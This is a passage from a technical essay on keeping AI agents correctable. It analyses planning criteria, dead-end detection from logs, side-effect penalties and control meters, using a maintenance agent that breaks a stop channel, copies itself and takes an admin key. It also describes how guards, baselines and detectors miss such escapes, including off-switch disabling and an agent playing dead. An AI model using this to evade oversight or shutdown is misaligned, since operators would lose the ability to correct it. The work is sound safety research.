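*J*(*s*) = min { *D*, min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *J*(*s′*) ] },

where *C*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of the action. No state now costs more than *D*. The result is an ordinary SSP with one extra action, "give up", which leads straight to the goal. In the paradoxical state, the planner pays 10 and doesn't try.

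This is a sensible model of missing a concert, one of Kolobov and colleagues' examples, but it fits oversight less well. To save 0.1, operators who follow the policy would abandon a 10% chance of stopping the agent. The agent also keeps running after they give up, so *D* has to include any damage the agent may do afterward.

With an infinite penalty, the planner first maximises the probability of success. Among the policies that achieve the maximum, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost over successful runs. To compute this cost, it removes the dead ends and multiplies the probability of each step from *s* to *s′* by *P\**(*s′*)/*P\**(*s*). In state 5, a repair then leads to state 4 with probability ½ × 1 ÷ ⅔ = ¾ and back to state 5 with probability ¼. Stopping the agent from state 4 takes three moves on average. The average *e* from state 5, counting only successful runs, is therefore

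*e* = 1 + ¾ × 3 + ¼ × *e*, which gives *e* = 4⅓.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty for dead ends leads to the same policies as an infinite one. A smaller penalty may give a risky action the same expected cost as one that always succeeds. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and has a 50% chance of ending in a dead end. With a penalty of *D* = 4, both have an expected cost of 3.

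They know of no principled way to choose *D*, but on 21 benchmark problems a value of 500 gave policies that were also optimal under an infinite penalty. The finite version ran at least ten times faster. Raising *D* to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, because the planner used good estimates to recognise most dead ends and assign them the full penalty immediately. Without those estimates, the finite version took orders of magnitude longer.

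### What is control worth?

Suppose the maintenance agent has to finish a job and leave the system in a state from which the operators can still correct it. A safe route takes 60 minutes because a person has to approve each step. A fast route takes 10 minutes but has a 1% risk of ending in an uncorrectable state. If that outcome carries a finite penalty of *D* minutes, the expected total for the fast route is 10 + 0.01*D*, which is lower than the safe route's 60 whenever *D* is below 5,000. A company that sets *D* below 5,000 treats the permanent loss of control as less bad than 5,000 minutes of delay, or about three and a half days.

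The threshold depends on the job. If the safe route took 600 minutes, *D* would have to exceed 59,000. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that no single penalty is high enough for every problem, and proves the same for discounting, which shrinks later costs by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.99, a loss of control 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

Small risks also add up. An agent that takes the fast route every time is more likely than not to have escaped control after 69 jobs, even though each decision looked reasonable given the penalty. Whoever sets *D* should therefore consider all the jobs the agent will do and how the company would replace an agent it could no longer stop.

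A planner that gives strict priority to probability never takes the fast route, however much time it would save. But it may also give up an enormous amount of time for a tiny gain in probability, as Freire and Delgado prove. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who is at home at 11 am and has to be at the airport by 11 pm. Leaving now gives a 99.9% chance of arriving on time and leaving in two hours gives 99.8%, so a planner with strict priority always leaves now.

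An agent whose top priority was to stay correctable might do no work at all. If every way of doing a job carried a one-in-a-billion risk of making the agent uncorrectable and idling carried none, the agent would idle. Making the finished job part of the goal prevents this, because an agent that idles never finishes. The planner might still choose a route that took a year over one that took an hour because the slower route was very slightly safer. Nobody can measure the agent's behaviour to one part in a billion, so the choice of route might depend on errors in the model.

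### Criteria between a price and strict priority

GUBS, the criterion that Freire and Delgado propose, gives each complete run a score:

*U* = *u*(*C*) + *K* if the run reaches the goal, and *U* = *u*(*C*) otherwise.

Here *C* is the total cost, and *u* falls as the cost rises but always stays between a minimum and a maximum. If *K* is larger than the gap between these limits, every successful run scores higher than every failed one. A policy with a lower chance of success can still win, but only if

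(lower chance) / (higher chance) > *K* / (gap + *K*).

With a gap of 1 and *K* = 99, the right-hand side is 0.99. The fast route succeeds with probability 0.99 and the safe one with probability 1, so an agent using GUBS wouldn't prefer the fast route, however slow the safe one is. No finite *D* gives this guarantee for all costs. According to Crispino and colleagues, only GUBS and one other criterion let the designer set such a limit at any level between 0 and 1. The agent would still accept a 0.5% risk if that saved enough time.

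One drawback of GUBS is that the best policy depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated, as *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* points out, so two agents in the same state may behave differently. With the exponential *u* that Freire and Delgado used in their tests, additional costs matter less as the total grows, so an agent would take more risks early in a job than late. Overseers who watched only the end would miss the riskier behavior.

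*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) instead limits the probability of failure and minimises cost within that limit. This is probably the easiest rule to explain to a company's board, but the best policy may involve choosing at random. With a limit of 0.5%, the agent could toss a coin before each job and take the fast route on heads. The overall risk would be 0.5% and the average time about 35 minutes, but half the jobs would carry a 1% risk. If overseers want every job to stay below 0.5%, they have to forbid the agent from choosing routes at random in this way.

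Overseers may also want to rank several goals, such as stopping the agent first and recovering its logs second. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) takes the goals in order and, for each one, keeps only the actions that give the highest chance of reaching it. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) ranks costs in a similar way. It can measure a cost by its total over a job or by its largest single step, so a designer could limit both.

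All these criteria need probabilities, and an average can hide how fragile a policy is. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) counts how many disturbances it takes to push a policy's chance of success below a required level. Suppose the agent normally idles, and each hostile move counts as a disturbance. In state 5, one disturbance is enough, because the agent can take the key after the first repair. In state 3, no finite number is enough, because the agent would have to interfere after every repair, forever, and the operators would surely notice. This measure distinguishes the two states without an estimate of how often the agent interferes.

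### Being corrected and staying correctable

An agent that maximises the probability of being corrected would have a reason to provoke a shutdown, an incentive that Soares and colleagues wanted to exclude.

*P\** avoids this problem if it describes only what the operators could achieve by trying. In state 1 it equals 1 whether or not they want to stop the agent. So a designer should use it to limit which states the agent may enter while it pursues some other goal, not as the goal.

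Even then, a high *P\** doesn't guarantee that correction will stay available, because it assumes that the operators act immediately. If they let one round pass first, their chances against the random agent change:

| State | Chance if they act now | Chance if they wait one round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 and 4 | 100% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 50% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% |

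States 1 and 2 have the same goal probability, but waiting is riskier in state 2, where the agent already holds the key. If the operators wait two rounds starting from state 1, the chance of reaching the goal falls to 71%, and it approaches zero if they keep waiting, because this agent never returns the key. A better rule would require the chance to stay high after the longest delay the operators might need, such as a night or a weekend.

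### How planners reuse the dead ends they find

Large probabilistic tasks may contain millions of dead ends, often for only a few reasons. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2010) give the example of a Mars rover that has flipped over, which can't reach its goal wherever it is and whichever way its wheels point. Their program, SixthSense, looks for these reasons as "nogoods", combinations of facts that make any state containing them a dead end.

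SixthSense first runs an ordinary planner that can choose the outcome of each action. It then works backwards from the resulting plans to find conditions under which each would work. A nogood must contradict all such conditions. In the maintenance example, one plan needs a working channel and no copy. Another repairs the channel, removes the copy and stops the agent, so it needs only the key. A nogood must therefore include "no key", and either "no channel" or "copy". SixthSense favours facts that are common among the dead ends already found, so after several visits to state 6 it would tend to pick "no channel".

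SixthSense uses only a sample of plans, so its first guess may be wrong. A relaxation test must then prove that no state matching the guess can reach the goal. If the test succeeds, SixthSense drops any facts from the guess that the proof doesn't need. The resulting rules never flag a state that can still reach the goal in the model, though they may miss some dead ends.

In a driving domain, SixthSense found the only nogood, "not alive", after ten dead ends. It cut memory use by up to 90% on the largest problems and running time by 30% to 50% on large ones. It also let planners solve some problems that had exceeded the 2 GB memory limit.

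PRP, a planner from 2012, generalises dead ends in a similar way and then identifies actions that might lead to them. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) describes this step and presents a successor, PR2. Applied to the nogood "no key and no channel", the step would forbid the maintenance agent from breaking the channel while the operators lack the key, and from taking the key while the channel is broken. The nogood "no key and copy" would give two more prohibitions. The most permissive guard for a passive agent blocks exactly the moves that these four prohibitions rule out.

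PRP and PR2 look for policies that are certain to succeed under fairness, so they also reject states with a goal probability between 0 and 1. They would therefore treat state 5 as a dead end, as Hofmann and Geffner's algorithm does.

Muise and colleagues tested five planners on 800 problems from 18 domains, with an hour and 4 GB of memory for each problem. They added up the share of problems solved in each domain, so a perfect score was 18. PR2 scored 17.75, PRP 13.65 and the best of the others 11.34. Removing PR2's estimate that penalises actions it may have to forbid lowered its score by 2.84, more than removing any other feature they tested. PRP also wrongly reported that the three simplest problems in one domain had no solution, and a guard with such a bug could block harmless work.

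## Can dead ends be learned from records when there is no model?

The methods so far all start from a model, which lists the possible actions and what each one does. A company may have no such model of the systems its AI agent can reach, but it probably has logs of what the agent did and how each job ended. Intensive-care doctors similarly have detailed records of past patients but no complete model of the human body. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, searched such records for conditions from which a patient would die whatever the doctors did, and for treatments that led to those conditions.

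### Falling off a bridge

The idea began as an aid to exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and may not detect its own fatal mistakes. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with many dead ends and distant rewards, such as crossing a bridge. A program that steps off the bridge keeps choosing actions while it falls, and gets no signal that it has failed until it lands.

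One remedy, tested on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge among other tasks, limits how often the program may choose each action. In the patent application *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) explain that all actions start out equally likely, under a "presumption of innocence". As the program learns that an action tends to lead to dead ends, it chooses that action less often. With fixed records the program can't explore, but people can use the same limits to identify which actions to avoid.

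### The security rule

For the medical version, Fatemi and colleagues divide the endings of past cases into good ones (the patient leaves intensive care) and bad ones (the patient dies). They then estimate two quantities for each state *s* and action *a*, assuming the best possible choices afterwards:

- *B*(*s*, *a*) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending.
- *G*(*s*, *a*) is the highest achievable probability of a good ending.

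*G* is the goal probability again, but estimated from data instead of calculated from a model. If every case eventually ends, *G* equals 1 − *B*, so either would be enough in theory. But estimates contain errors, and learning the two separately lets us check one against the other.

*B* has three parts:

*B*(*s*, *a*) = *P* + *F* + *M*

*P* is the probability that the action leads directly to a dead end, and *F* is the probability that it leads directly to a bad ending. *M* is the probability that it avoids both at first but still ends badly despite the best later choices.

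The security condition concerns only *P* and *F*. If *P* + *F* is at least λ, a secure policy chooses the action at most 1 − λ of the time. For example, an action that leads to a dead end or a bad ending 80% of the time should make up no more than 20% of choices. Applying this condition directly requires knowing which states are dead ends, because *P* depends on them, but *B* can be learned without a list of dead ends. Since *M* is never negative, *B* is at least *P* + *F*, so 1 − *B* is at most 1 − λ whenever *P* + *F* is at least λ. A policy is therefore secure if it chooses each action with a probability of at most 1 − *B*, the best remaining hope.

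In state 5 of the maintenance example, the channel is broken, a copy is running and the operators hold the key. The agent again picks each of its four moves with probability 1/4. We assume that operators who can no longer stop the agent eventually write the server off, which counts as the bad ending.

| Operators' move in state 5 | *P* | *M* | *B* | Limit (1 − *B*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
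| repair the channel | 25% | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| remove the copy | 25% | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| wait | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

All three moves carry the same immediate risk, because the agent may take the key next. Waiting gets a lower limit because it leaves both faults in place and exposes the operators to more risk later.

The rule is weaker than the word "secure" suggests. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end and otherwise changes nothing, and a safe alternative exists. The rule allows the risky action 90% of the time, and a policy that takes it that often has a 61% chance of reaching the dead end within ten rounds. The rule may also be impossible to follow. If there are only two actions and each has an 80% risk, the limits add up to 40%, but the operators have to choose one of the actions every time. For overseers, *B* is probably more useful for flagging risky actions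 or blocking them outright than for limiting how often they are taken.

### A toy test and 19,611 patients

Fatemi and colleagues first tried the method on Life-Gate, a grid in which a program has to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". Once the program enters one zone, it drifts towards a death gate whatever it does, with a 70% chance of moving one square closer at each step. The program receives only its own coordinates, which don't mark the zone. Although the researchers stopped the training early, a threshold of 0.7 for both estimates separated most dead ends from the other states, but missed some along the zone's top row.

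The next experiment used a Boston hospital's records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 19,611 patients, 1,881 died. For every four-hour period, the data contained 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, which combined five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state, and two others estimated *B* and *G*. Because deaths were rare, every training batch of 64 steps included two final steps from patients who had died.

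A treatment got a red flag if *B* was at least 0.25 and *G* at most 0.75. A patient's state got one if the median values over all 25 treatments passed the same thresholds. On patients the networks hadn't seen, 2,660 survivors and 282 who died, the flags appeared as follows:

| Hours before the end of the record | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors |
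| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude from the 24-hour figures that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. They also report that the estimates deteriorated significantly 4 to 8 hours before clinicians intervened. They looked more closely at 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, and found that the two groups had similar estimates until the first flag. Afterwards the survivors improved, while the estimates for the others soon collapsed.

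False alarms were rare, but 78% of the patients who died still had no red flag four hours before the end. A red flag also does not establish a dead end, since an estimated 25% risk of death was enough to raise one. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

### What records cannot prove

A state is a dead end only if every possible treatment from it would fail, but records contain only the treatments that doctors gave. A recovery shows that none of that patient's earlier states was a dead end, whereas a death shows only that one sequence of treatments failed. Some recorded deaths don't show even that, because the study counted patients as dead from the last record before an imminent death, including patients who asked to stop treatment or whom staff disconnected from life support. These patients may have been beyond saving, but this can't be confirmed from the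 data.

The flags also don't prove that a treatment did harm. Doctors often give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a harmless treatment can look dangerous if the measurements don't fully capture how ill someone is. The finding about 12% of treatments is therefore an estimate that clinical trials would have to confirm. The researchers hadn't tested the method at a second hospital either.

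Gaps in the data are a more general problem. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central danger of learning from fixed data is having to estimate the value of actions that never appear in the records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Zanette that uses a branching tree with a single best endpoint. Records that miss this endpoint contain no information about the best first choice, and the number of samples needed can double with every extra step. A tree with 20 successive two-way choices has about a million endpoints.

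Fatemi and colleagues reduce this problem by having a program identify only the actions that certainly lead to dead ends, rather than find the best treatment. The program then needs accurate values only for those actions, but its records must still include what happened after such actions.

### Recovery policies and worst cases

Later versions changed what the estimates measure. An earlier method, Recovery RL, judges safety by what would happen if the learner kept control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares such a learner to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are unsafe. Its method instead trains a separate recovery policy, like an expert who can take the wheel, and blocks an action only if even the expert would probably fail afterwards. This fits oversight well, since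 what matters is whether the operators could still regain control.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their guard keeps the program out of dead ends, but only if nothing happens by chance and every dead end leads to visible failure within *H* steps. The guard's threshold is γ*ᴴ*, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and *H* = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.00004. A learned estimate is unlikely to be that accurate. An agent that has escaped control might run for far more than 1,000 steps before anyone noticed. The method also needs records of unsafe runs to learn from.

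Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the original sepsis method can be too optimistic because it uses only average outcomes. Their version estimates the full distribution of outcomes and averages the worst part, for example the worst tenth. If a case can end only well or badly, averaging the worst tenth turns a 5% risk of a bad ending into 50%, and any risk of 10% or more into 100%.

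On 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database, this version raised warnings an average of about 10 hours earlier. It had a 79% chance of ranking a random patient who died as more at risk than a random survivor, compared with 66% for the original. Much of the gain may come from a penalty that Killian and colleagues also added to stop the program from overrating actions missing from the records. With this penalty alone, the original method reached 77%.

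*TW-CRL* (2025) addresses the related problem of how a program can learn to avoid hidden traps that carry no label or penalty, but it assumes that successful endings are clearly defined.

### Records of AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to predict from partial runs whether an agent built on a language model will fail at its task. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, and the classifiers predicted eventual failure from the first round. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of the model's uncertainty were little help in predicting failure early in long research tasks. Early prediction probably depends heavily on which signal a monitor uses.

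Learning from records also depends on accurate labels. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses the first critical error that an agent doesn't correct to separate sound partial runs from those already on the way to failure. But *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that people and language models often misjudge where a run went wrong. The researchers restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. They also had four leading language models read the runs and mark the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't drop at all, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step where it dropped most.

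Shen and colleagues also certified a "point of no return" in each run. At each tested point after it, the agent's chance of success was below 15% with 95% confidence. By their formula, 16 failures in 16 restarts are enough to show this at one point. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take 268 failures in a row, and no number of failures could show that it is zero. The result also applies only to that agent with its remaining number of steps, whereas a dead end in planning is a dead end for every policy.

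### Too few bad endings

All of this work concerns failed tasks or medical outcomes. Applying it to oversight is hard because there are few or no recorded cases of permanent loss of control over an AI agent, whereas the sepsis networks learned from about 1,500 deaths. If the records contain no bad endings, the correct estimate of *B* from those records is zero everywhere, and the security rule allows every action. A designer could instead assume that every untried action leads to a dead end, but Fatemi and colleagues note that this may increase false alarms.

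Even a real loss of control might leave no bad ending in the logs. In state 6, operators without the key can only wait while the agent keeps running. Since the case never ends, *B* stays at zero. *G* is also zero, but a red flag requires both estimates to pass their thresholds, so no flag appears. To record a bad ending, someone would have to declare control lost after a fixed time. A company may also fail to notice a second copy of an agent, whereas a hospital notices when a patient dies. If the operators stop the original and never find the copy, their records will show a successful stop.

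Simulation could supply the missing cases. A company could restart its agent from recorded states in an isolated test system, have scripted operators try to stop it, and count how often they succeed. This would adapt Shen and colleagues' method by replacing the coding test with a stop test. It would probably take many restarts, since they needed an average of 331 per run. They also discarded about a quarter of the runs they tried to replay because the results weren't reproducible, even with the network disconnected, and many routes out of human control probably involve the network. If the company knows the test system's rules, it could give them to a planner instead, so learning is mainly useful for systems that are too complicated to describe.

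Temporary failures are easier to collect than dead ends and could be used as a substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that most already contained evidence that could have been used to stop the failure, so ordinary failures may offer useful warning signs. But a detector trained on stop commands that failed at first would learn to recognise a broken channel or a running copy. It would give the same label to state 3, where the operators can repair the channel, and state 6, where they can't. It would also miss state 2, where the stop command still works but the agent already holds the key.

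Fatemi and colleagues warn that neural networks trained in this way tend to overestimate values, which makes *B* too low and *G* too high, so the detector misses more dead ends. One cause is that the program bases a state's value on the action with the highest estimate. If operators have ten ways to stop an agent, none of which works any more, and the program's estimates for them contain random errors, the largest upward error sets the value of the state. Using the median estimate to raise flags helps, but it can cause false alarms if nine of the ten methods are useless and the last one works.

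Stop drills would provide better data without requiring a disaster, because each successful drill shows that correction was possible from that state. They would also show which stop methods still work. The detector should not count a method as working until someone has tested it in a drill.

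## Can a gradual loss of control be noticed before the last step?

Suppose the operators wait while the maintenance agent breaks the stop channel, starts a copy of itself, and then takes the admin key. A detector that assumes the agent is passive raises no alarm after the first two steps, because the operators could still recover. It raises one only after the third step, when recovery is no longer possible.

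### Four measures on one path

To get an earlier warning, overseers need a quantity that changes before the detector's answer does. There are at least four candidates:

- the goal probability *P\** of stopping the agent, here against the random agent
- the number of independent ways to stop the agent, meaning ways that have no required fact in common
- the number of moves the operators need to stop a passive agent
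- the distance to the nearest uncorrectable state, in agent moves

In state 1 the operators have two independent ways to correct the agent. They can stop it directly, which requires a working channel and no copy of the agent, or they can use the key to restore both conditions.

| State | Agent's latest move | Alarm | Goal probability | Independent ways | Moves to stop | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
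| 1 | none | no | 100% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | breaks the channel | no | 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | starts a copy | no | 67% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | takes the key | yes | 0% | 0 | can't stop it | 0 |

The goal probability changes only after the second move, while the other three measures change after the first. If the agent took the key first and then broke the channel, the goal probability and the number of moves would both stay at their best values until the last step. Only the number of ways and the distance would give a warning in state 2.

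Those two measures agree throughout this example, but they can differ. If a backup key sits on the same server as the main key, the operators have two ways to stop the agent but are only one move from losing both. The distance is therefore the safer measure, but it takes more computation because a program has to search through the agent's possible moves as well as the operators'.

A guard that required a distance of 2 would keep the process in state 1 and block every move that changes anything. It seems better to have someone check when the distance is 1. The measure gives almost no warning against an opposing agent. State 3 is already uncorrectable against such an agent, so the distance is 1 at the start and 0 once the channel breaks.

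Operators can also use stop drills to measure how long a stop takes, which doesn't require a model. If a stop that used to take one minute now takes ten, they have lost some control even though every drill succeeded.

### Relative reachability

A more general approach is to measure everything that people could still bring about. The post *corrigibility much more detail than anyone wants to read* suggests counting the reachable states and comparing that number with what it would be if the agent didn't exist. A plain count can mislead, though. On the path above, the number of states that the operators can reach by themselves goes from two to three to five, then drops to one. It rises at first because each repairable fault adds states that the operators can pass through on the way back to state 1. The post also suggests rougher signs of shrinking options. One of these, the presence of sub-agents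 that are hard to turn off, would have given a warning at the second move.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at which states have become harder to reach instead of how many there are. They wanted to stop agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without having to list every kind of damage in advance. For two states *s* and *x*, they define the reachability of *x* from *s* as

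*R*(*s*; *x*) = max over policies of E[γ*ᴺ*],

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get to *x* and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, this is the goal probability with *x* as the goal. With a smaller γ, states that take longer to reach also score lower. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s′*:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ over states *x* of max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

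where |*S*| is the number of states. The agent then receives its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty. An agent may still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it has a reason to walk around the vase.

The formula also applies to the operators' moves in the example, with "stopped" as a ninth state and each agent move compared with idling. With γ = 0.9, the agent's three moves have penalties of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.48. With γ = 1, the first two penalties are zero because the operators can still reach every state they could reach before. The discounted version gives an early warning only because it takes time into account.

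But Krakovna and colleagues measure which states the agent can reach, not which states its overseers can reach. With γ = 1, the agent incurs no penalty for taking the key, because it could hand the key back. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same point about two later methods, which also protect the agent's options. To preserve human control, a designer would have to base the penalty on the states the overseers can reach.

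### Attainable utility preservation

One of those later methods is attainable utility preservation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

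Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ᵢ* |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ*ᵢ* *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is its task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designers really care about. An action that ruins many unrelated goals probably ruins the right one too, and in one test five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the damage.

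Relative reachability counts only decreases, whereas this penalty also counts increases. Turner and colleagues included increases with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators becomes more able to pursue its auxiliary goals, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea on small grids. In the off-switch test, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, and it can't reach its goal without disabling it. The best outcome is therefore a shutdown with the task unfinished. The full method passed this test and four others, which checked for irreversible damage, collisions with a person, interference with others and undoing its own work. An ordinary learner failed three of the five. Relative reachability failed two, including the off-switch test, though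 they expected it to pass all five if it used their design choices.

A simpler version of their method also failed the off-switch test, for a reason that matters for any gradual loss of control. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch at the first step is then worth 250, while doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, even though the agent is really choosing between staying on forever and shutting down. The full method fixes this by simulating several further steps of inaction after each option.

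Even the full method mainly discourages an agent from escaping a shutdown it expects. If the operators don't plan to stop the agent, breaking the channel may hardly affect what the agent can achieve, so the penalty may be small unless some auxiliary goals depend on the channel.

These experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used grids small enough to calculate every value. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents and adjust its weight as failures occur. They consider this approach less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

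### What should the agent be compared with?

Both penalties depend on a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues showed that each obvious choice can give the agent a bad incentive:

| Baseline | Compares the current state with | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | the state when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. |
| Inaction | the state if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, and puts it back. |
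| Stepwise inaction | the state if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent pays nothing for harm that would also happen if it did nothing. |

The first two results come from their experiments. In the sushi test, eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that tries to preserve the starting state has a reason to prevent it. In the vase test, the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation from the inaction baseline. A maintenance agent with that baseline might similarly repair a stop channel that had failed on its own, and then break it again.

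The stepwise baseline did best in these tests when combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the baseline's weakness with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling the coffee itself. For overseers, the equivalent might be an admin key that expires at midnight unless the agent renews it, since an agent that lets the key expire has done nothing and gets no penalty.

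This baseline also changes as the agent acts, so once the channel is broken, later comparisons start from a world in which it is broken. A guard based only on the penalty for each move could therefore allow a long series of small losses, so overseers would also need to track the running total.

Both groups found that agents disabled the off-switch if the penalty counted only decreases relative to an inaction baseline. With a starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, but the agent that Turner and colleagues tested disabled it unless the penalty weight λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tuned this weight separately for each test, which may explain the difference.

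*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions another possible baseline, which Kosoy suggested in 2021. It is how well an agent would do if it always delegated to the human. A competent human would renew the key, so letting it expire would count as a loss. The designer would need a good model of what the human would do, and any mistakes the human tends to make would become part of the baseline.

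### A meter for lost control

Nayebi, whose framework ranks several objectives for the agent, also adds a direct measure of gradual loss. A "control meter" *L* starts at 0 and reaches 1 when control is gone. After each action *a*, it changes to

*L*ₜ₊₁ = min{1, *L*ₜ + η(*a*) + ξₜ},

where η(*a*) is a risk between 0 and 1 that the designer assigns to the action, and ξₜ is random noise that averages zero. To count as corrigible, an agent must never make a move that raises the expected value of the meter above what it would be if the agent did nothing.

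Suppose the designer assigns a risk of 0.4 each to breaking the channel, starting a copy and taking the key. Without noise, the meter on the path above goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1, which is a useful early warning. But risks can't be negative, so handing the key back wouldn't lower the meter. The risk depends only on the action, so taking the key adds 0.4 both in state 1, where the operators can still stop the agent directly, and in state 3, where the key is their last way to recover.

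The condition on the agent's moves allows only actions with zero risk until the meter is full, because doing nothing has zero risk and no action has less. Under this condition, only noise can move the meter, so it doesn't measure gradual loss. A designer could relax the condition by giving the agent a risk budget for each job, but Nayebi's proof wouldn't cover that. The comparison with doing nothing also has the same gap as the stepwise baseline, since an agent that lets the key expire meets the condition.

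Nayebi proves a limit on how likely the meter is to rise above a level *x* within *T* steps, provided that the agent meets his other safety conditions:

Probability ≤ exp(−*x*²/(2*T*)).

The meter can't exceed 1, so only levels below 1 matter. For 100 steps, the formula gives at least exp(−1/200), or about 0.995, at these levels, so the theorem guarantees only that the chance of a nearly complete loss of control is no more than about 99.5%. The limit is about 95% for ten steps and 61% for a single step.

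The proof gives the same formula, so this isn't a misprint. It uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a random quantity is likely to rise if it never rises on average. The inequality needs a maximum size for each step, and the proof uses 1, the meter's entire range, which allows for the meter to go from empty to full in a single step.

Under the strict condition, each step changes the meter by no more than the noise, which allows a better limit. If the noise never exceeds 0.01, the same inequality puts the chance of passing 0.5 within 100 steps at about four in a million. However, this works only if the meter can fall below zero. Nayebi defines the meter as lying between 0 and 1, but the proof deals only with the upper end of that range. If the meter starts at 0 and can't go lower, noise of plus or minus 0.01 leaves it at either 0.01 or 0, so it rises on average even when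 the agent does nothing, which the proof assumes doesn't happen.

The proof also assumes that the agent obeys the condition on the meter. The theorem's safety conditions rule out unapproved actions, lies and high-impact steps, but they don't include this one. An action that a person approved could therefore still have a positive risk.

### When the environment changes

An agent that shuts down reliably in tests may stop doing so after its surroundings change, even if nobody alters the agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* examines how large the change can be before this happens, with separate answers for two kinds of agent.

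The first kind comes close to maximising a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible score reaches shutdown in at most *N* steps on average. Then, by the theorem, if the change to the environment is small enough, every policy within ε/2 of the best score still shuts down in at most *N* + 1 steps on average. The size of a change depends on how much it alters the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next.

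The result holds only if no other state in the new environment closely resembles shutdown. Otherwise, an arbitrarily small change can allow the agent to play dead, and near-optimal agents may then never shut down. The theorem also doesn't give a figure for "sufficiently small", and the paper warns that the permitted change may be too small to be useful.

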